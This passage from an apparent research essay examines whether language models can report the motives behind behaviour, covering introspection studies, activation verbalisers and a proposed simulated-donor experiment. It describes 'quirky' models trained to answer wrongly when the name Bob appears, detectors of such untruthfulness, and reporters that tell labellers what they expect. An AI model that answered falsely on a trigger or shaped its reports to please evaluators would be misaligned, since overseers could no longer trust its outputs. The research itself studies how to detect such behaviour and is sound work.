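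Researchers know little about what Centaur's variables represent. Binz and colleagues found that its internal activity predicts brain scans of people doing psychological tasks better than Llama's does. This is encouraging because they hadn't trained Centaur on brain scans, but it doesn't show which variable, if any, represents a motive.

Critics doubt that Centaur represents what the participants were trying to do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to always choose the letter J. A person would have chosen J, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests it had picked up patterns in the answers themselves. A predictor could likewise forecast Dana's next gift from the rhythm of her earlier ones. Its forecasts might be excellent, but it would have no weight for need or for an audience,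 so a direct translator would have no values to read from it.

Language models can also predict some preferences without any training on experiments. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, used 28 life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed pairs of stories to a broadly representative sample of Americans and asked which life they would prefer. Their analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, before the survey's results were public, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

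Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is partly because individuals answer erratically, so the researchers estimated that noise separately. They conclude that the model picks the option most people prefer in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. They also calculated how much income the model's choices implied a longer life and avoiding hardship at work were worth. Both figures were within 50 per cent of the human ones.

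These results support the assumption behind Marks's plan, because the model seems to contain quantitative information about what people want that it didn't get from any published estimate. But this information is about Americans in general. The researchers call recovering a particular individual's preferences the strongest possible test, and accept that they can't establish that the model can do this. They also studied only the model's choices, so we don't know whether its variables include anything like a weight for longevity that a reporter could read.

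A language model learns to answer questions about what somebody wants largely from what people write, and people probably describe what someone did more often and more accurately than why they did it. If we ask what Dana wants, the model may just repeat the usual explanation for giving to charity. We could instead give the model many candidate goals, have it forecast what a person with each goal would do, and keep the goals whose forecasts match Dana's records. This method would use what the model knows about behaviour, but it could not distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour.

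Asking for reasons can also change the forecast. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) used language models to stand in for members of the public in an experiment on affordable housing. Asking the models to give a reason before answering changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. In those cases, the reason can't have described how the model reached its original answer, because the model gave a different answer when asked for a reason.

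*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests avoiding the model's words altogether. Researchers would train a model to simulate people and then apply a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the model's internal state into a small number of active features. This is close to Marks's plan, but the paper treats the features as ideas for follow-up studies with people, not as findings about anybody's values.

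*AI and My Values* (2026) tested value reports on the people they described. A language model read participants' casual conversations, rated how much each person held 19 values, and gave its reasons. One man had never mentioned a certain topic, so the model treated it as unimportant to him and explained, in his voice, that it was "not really something I think about". He seemed to accept this. So if we judge a value report by whether the person agrees with it, a fluent report can seem correct because it persuaded them.

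### Reports with a known answer

Nobody knows the true weights behind a real person's choices, so some researchers have invented characters and set the weights themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made up choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the weights. They then used the models' choices between new options to work out the weights the models had learned, which correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones.

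The researchers then asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute when choosing for Macbeth, using separate conversations so that the model couldn't look back at its choices. Versions of the models that had never trained on the characters' choices gave answers almost unrelated to the learned weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense was little help in guessing them. The trained models did much better. Training them to report the correct weights for half of the characters further improved their answers about the other half.

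| Whose weights the model reported | Model | Correlation before training on reports | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with random weights | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Characters with random weights | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| New characters | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| New characters | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The 100 new characters' choices had never appeared in training, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Learning to report weights still helped. The best figures are not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people reporting how they chose between homes.

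*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field. But unlike value labels, the labels in this experiment were certain to be correct, because the researchers had chosen the weights themselves, as in an induced-value experiment. The weights were also random, so an onlooker's guess about Macbeth was useless. A reporter that imitated onlookers would have matched the labels very poorly, so training did not reward imitation. Labels about real donors do reward it, because onlookers are usually right about them.

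The results for the new characters are less conclusive, because a model could guess some preferences from what is known about a character, such as that Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal. It could improve by guessing more carefully, without reading anything inside itself. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose as Macbeth may simply have taught them to describe his tastes too.

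In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, multiple-choice questions with a hint, and trained it to report how its answer would change without the hint. The labels described the model's behaviour before this training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so some labels were wrong by the end. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model's reports matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for a task about moral judgements and 63 per cent for one about refusing requests.

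This happened only when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the behaviour moved further from the labels, and the reports fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The penalty also seems to have made the reports depend more on the process that produced the answers. The researchers copied pieces of the model's internal state from one question to another and measured how much each change affected the answer and the report. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it.

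Guo and colleagues then replaced some of the correct labels with random wrong ones. The reports still followed the model's own behaviour when at least 70 per cent of the labels were right, but no longer did at 60 per cent. In another test, they took labels from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The correct report for Llama was the same as the correct report for Qwen in only 53 per cent of cases. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's reports matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

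The Llama result counts against the idea that training always turns a reporter into an imitator of its labellers. Llama's labels were systematically wrong about Qwen because they described Llama's own habits, so a reporter that predicted Llama would have fitted them better. But Qwen could already work out its own answers and probably had no ready-made model of Llama. A predictor of people is in a different position because it has learned both what dinner guests say and what donors do. Christiano's argument is also about what happens as labels keep accumulating, and an ordinary training run may stop long before the argument applies.

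A reporter can also be accurate without reading anything. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30. The researchers trained models using the outcomes of many such tests as labels, and the models became much better at predicting how new edits would change their own behaviour.

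But a second model, trained on the same data about the first, predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The first model's reports may therefore have come from what it had learned from the labels rather than from anything it could read in itself. Earlier work, including *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), had found that models have an advantage when they explain themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that models' access to their own workings is possible in favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

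A reporter trained on sound experiments with donors might likewise be right about most new donors because it has learned what usually influences them. It would be most likely to fail on an unusual donor. The form of the report also matters. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to write explanations instead of answering yes or no. The explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

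### Reporters that don't read

Language models called *activation verbalisers*, which include natural language autoencoders, are meant to put another model's internal state into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested two methods on questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalisers work, such as which currency a country uses. But Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent of them correctly both when it read the state by the better method and when it was given only the text. Another model, Ministral, did better with the text alone, at 68 per cent against 61.

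The paper's experiments with fictional people are more informative. The researchers trained a target model on six facts about each person, such as their country and favourite food, then used a verbaliser to try to recover them from the target's state. The verbaliser had no other information about these people, so it had to read the state or guess. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the person's name, the better method got 72 per cent of the countries right. It got 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and none when they invented both the names and the facts. With the shuffled facts, the verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

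In a reverse test, the researchers trained the verbalisers, but not the target, on invented facts. A faithful verbaliser would have found none of these facts in the target. Instead, the verbalisers reported facts from their own training as if they came from the target, and answered 12 to 50 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the kind of fact.

This means a value reporter built from a language model could also go wrong by relying on theories the model already contains about why people give to charity. It might answer "need" about Dana without reading her motives or working out what the dinner guests believe, and we could not tell it apart from a human simulator on her case alone.

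More varied training helps somewhat. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in guessing nearby words. They then rebuilt the test with shuffled facts about 100 fictional people and gave the target only a sentence containing the person's name. For three open models, the verbalisers found the right fact about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without the training. The figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35 per cent. These scores are low, but a simple classifier scored only 25 per cent on a related set of facts, so the information may be hard to find in the target's state by any method. The researchers warn that their verbalisers often guess wrongly and haven't learned to express doubt.

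The test resembles Dana's case if the predictor learned about her private gifts during training and we then give it only her name. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading a model's state can beat reading its conversation only in cases like this, because training has put something into the model that the conversation lacks. The three models with different secret words in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* were also such cases.

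In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of bloggers, the native language of people writing essays in English, and the period of old books. They worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own internal state at a few points in the text than from the text itself. Its state therefore held information about the writer that it didn't use when asked directly. A stronger model could still get such information from the text, since Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger, did far better with the text alone.

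Verbalisers have been much less helpful for identifying motives and other causes of behaviour than for identifying facts such as someone's native language. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools that read the model's internal state than with the transcript alone. Descriptions from one of the tools, a natural language autoencoder, almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. After the first 100 of 500 training steps, the descriptions in Bazzani and Mossing stopped getting better at revealing whether a misleading hint had changed an answer.

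A verbaliser's description of Dana might therefore include both need and an audience without showing which of them moves her. This could happen because the state doesn't contain the answer. We have supposed that *z* contains the predictor's weights for need and an audience. In a real network, the effect of an audience may depend on the fixed connections between variables, while the state records only that an audience is present tonight. A reporter would then need access to the connections, or to forecasts for several different evenings.

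Training can also teach a reporter to ignore information it could read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes verbalisers that developed blind spots for particular concepts because of further training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained language models to report simple internal signals. Ordinary training on correct labels produced reports that bypassed the signal. Changing the signal during training fixed this, and the fix carried over to other positions in the text. The signals were much simpler than motives, but the result supports using such edits to train a value reporter as well as to test it.

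### When two explanations fit the examples

Training on clean labels leaves a reporter with two explanations that fit equally well. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanation language models use in a similar situation. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to be specialists in family medicine. An assistant could learn either that the patient wants explanations or that the patient wants family medicine.

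In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 past choices by a user. For example, the user might always have picked a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that is just. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the wording is swapped, so that the option that avoids harm is informal and the just one is formal. The researchers put 12,000 such questions to each of nine models. On average, the models followed the value in 30 per cent of cases and the surface feature, such as formal wording, in the other 70. All nine followed the value less than half the time, and larger models did so slightly less often than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped a little, but they still mostly followed the surface feature.

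The models may have been right, because a user who cared only about formal language would have made the same past choices. The benchmark measures which explanation a model chooses when the evidence fits more than one. People often judge that others care more about avoiding harm than about tone, so choosing tone would often lead a model to misread them. It is harder to say which explanation would count as the surface feature for a reporter attached to a predictor, because Dana's motive and the guests' opinion of her may both be variables deep inside the model. The nine models also learned from examples in a prompt, whereas training a reporter changes its weights.

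Earlier work tested whether a model that gives wrong answers still represents the correct ones internally. In 2023 and 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to answer questions correctly unless the name Bob appeared in the prompt, in which case the models made systematic errors. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on prompts without the name and applied them to prompts with it. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in accuracy scores between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it had trained on.

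This shows that a model can keep track of the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a reporter trained on clean labels can sometimes find the right answer. However, the questions had clear right answers, and such a probe is probably too simple to work out what a labeller would believe. A reporter that can describe motives in words would need to be more complex, so it could more easily become a simulator.

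Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flagged untruthful answers very reliably. In 2025, David Johnston and colleagues tried many such detectors on quirky models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The suggestible evaluators of Harris and colleagues are closer to our labellers because their errors were predictable. Describing those errors to the model only partly helped.

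### The missing experiment

An experiment on value reporters could combine parts of these designs, beginning with tens of thousands of simulated donors. Each donor would have random weights for need, an audience and a few other things, such as being asked in person. A formula like Dana's would turn the weights into gifts.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) simulates people in a more lifelike way, by telling a language model to imagine that it greatly values power, for example, or tradition. Across seven models, the relationships among the resulting values resembled those in human surveys, with correlations of around 0.8. But the simulated people's behaviour reflects the model's associations between values and behaviour, so a reporter could use the same associations to guess their values. Random weights are better for a first test because they make such guesses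 useless.

The predictor would train on the donors' public and private gifts and on labellers' remarks about some of the donors. Without the remarks, it might have no model of the labellers, which would make imitating them harder than in real life. Training a second predictor without the remarks would show how much the remarks matter.

The researchers would then have to check what the predictor had learned, because a translator would repeat the predictor's mistakes. They could fit weights to the predictor's forecasts, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and grade the reports against those weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) grades models' reports about their own preferences this way and calls the result faithfulness.

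The labellers could be simple programs that see part of a donor's record and decide whether need or an audience matters more. They overlook anything that never varies in what they see. If a donor always had an audience, they answer "need", as Dana's dinner guests do. If every cause was in great need, they answer "an audience". Each donor's file would record which gifts the labellers saw, so that a reporter could learn to imitate them. The test would use four groups of donors:

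| What the labellers saw | What matters more | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter with a stock theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always an audience | Need | Need | Need | Need |
| Always an audience | Audience | Audience | Need | Need |
| Always great need | Audience | Audience | Audience | Need |
| Always great need | Need | Need | Audience | Need |

Only the translator is right about all four groups. The last group distinguishes a human simulator from a reporter that relies on the stock theory that people give because of need. The first and third groups reveal a reporter that has merely learned to contradict labellers with a partial view.

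The reporters would train on labels for other donors, under three conditions. In the first, a tenth of the labels would be wrong because the labellers had a partial view, and in the second, a tenth would be wrong at random. In the third, the researchers would delete every wrong label, but keep those that the labellers got right from a partial view. On the argument from label error, the first condition should produce the most simulators, and their share should grow as the number of labels rises from, say, a thousand to a million. If simulators were just as common after the deletion, the cause would have to be that imitation is easier to learn, and removing wrong labels would not be enough to prevent it.

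With 1,000 test donors in each group, sampling error would rarely move a score by more than about three percentage points. Differences between training runs could be much larger, as they were for Harris and colleagues, so each condition might need 20 or more reporters. The researchers should also train more reporters on only what the labellers saw, to show how well a reporter can do without the predictor. They could train others while editing the predictor's variables, to test whether this prevents simulators as it prevented the bypassing of simple signals.

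Experiments should also vary the labellers' bias, in case the result depends on one kind of mistake. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which values they saw in social media posts. For 8 of 19 values, how strongly a person held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. Simulated labellers could each weight values differently and tend to name the ones they weight most. Their mistakes would then depend on their own values as well as on what they had seen.

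A more ambitious version would separate what drives a donor from what the donor endorses. Every simulated donor would receive an offer to make all their future gifts anonymous, and a second set of weights would determine who accepts. Some of those who accept would be people like Dana, who are moved more by an audience than by need. The researchers would ask the reporter what moves each donor and what the donor would want to be moved by. Labellers who didn't know about the offer would tend to answer both questions the same way. A reporter that reads the predictor should answer the two questions differently for donors who are moved by an audience but would accept the offer.
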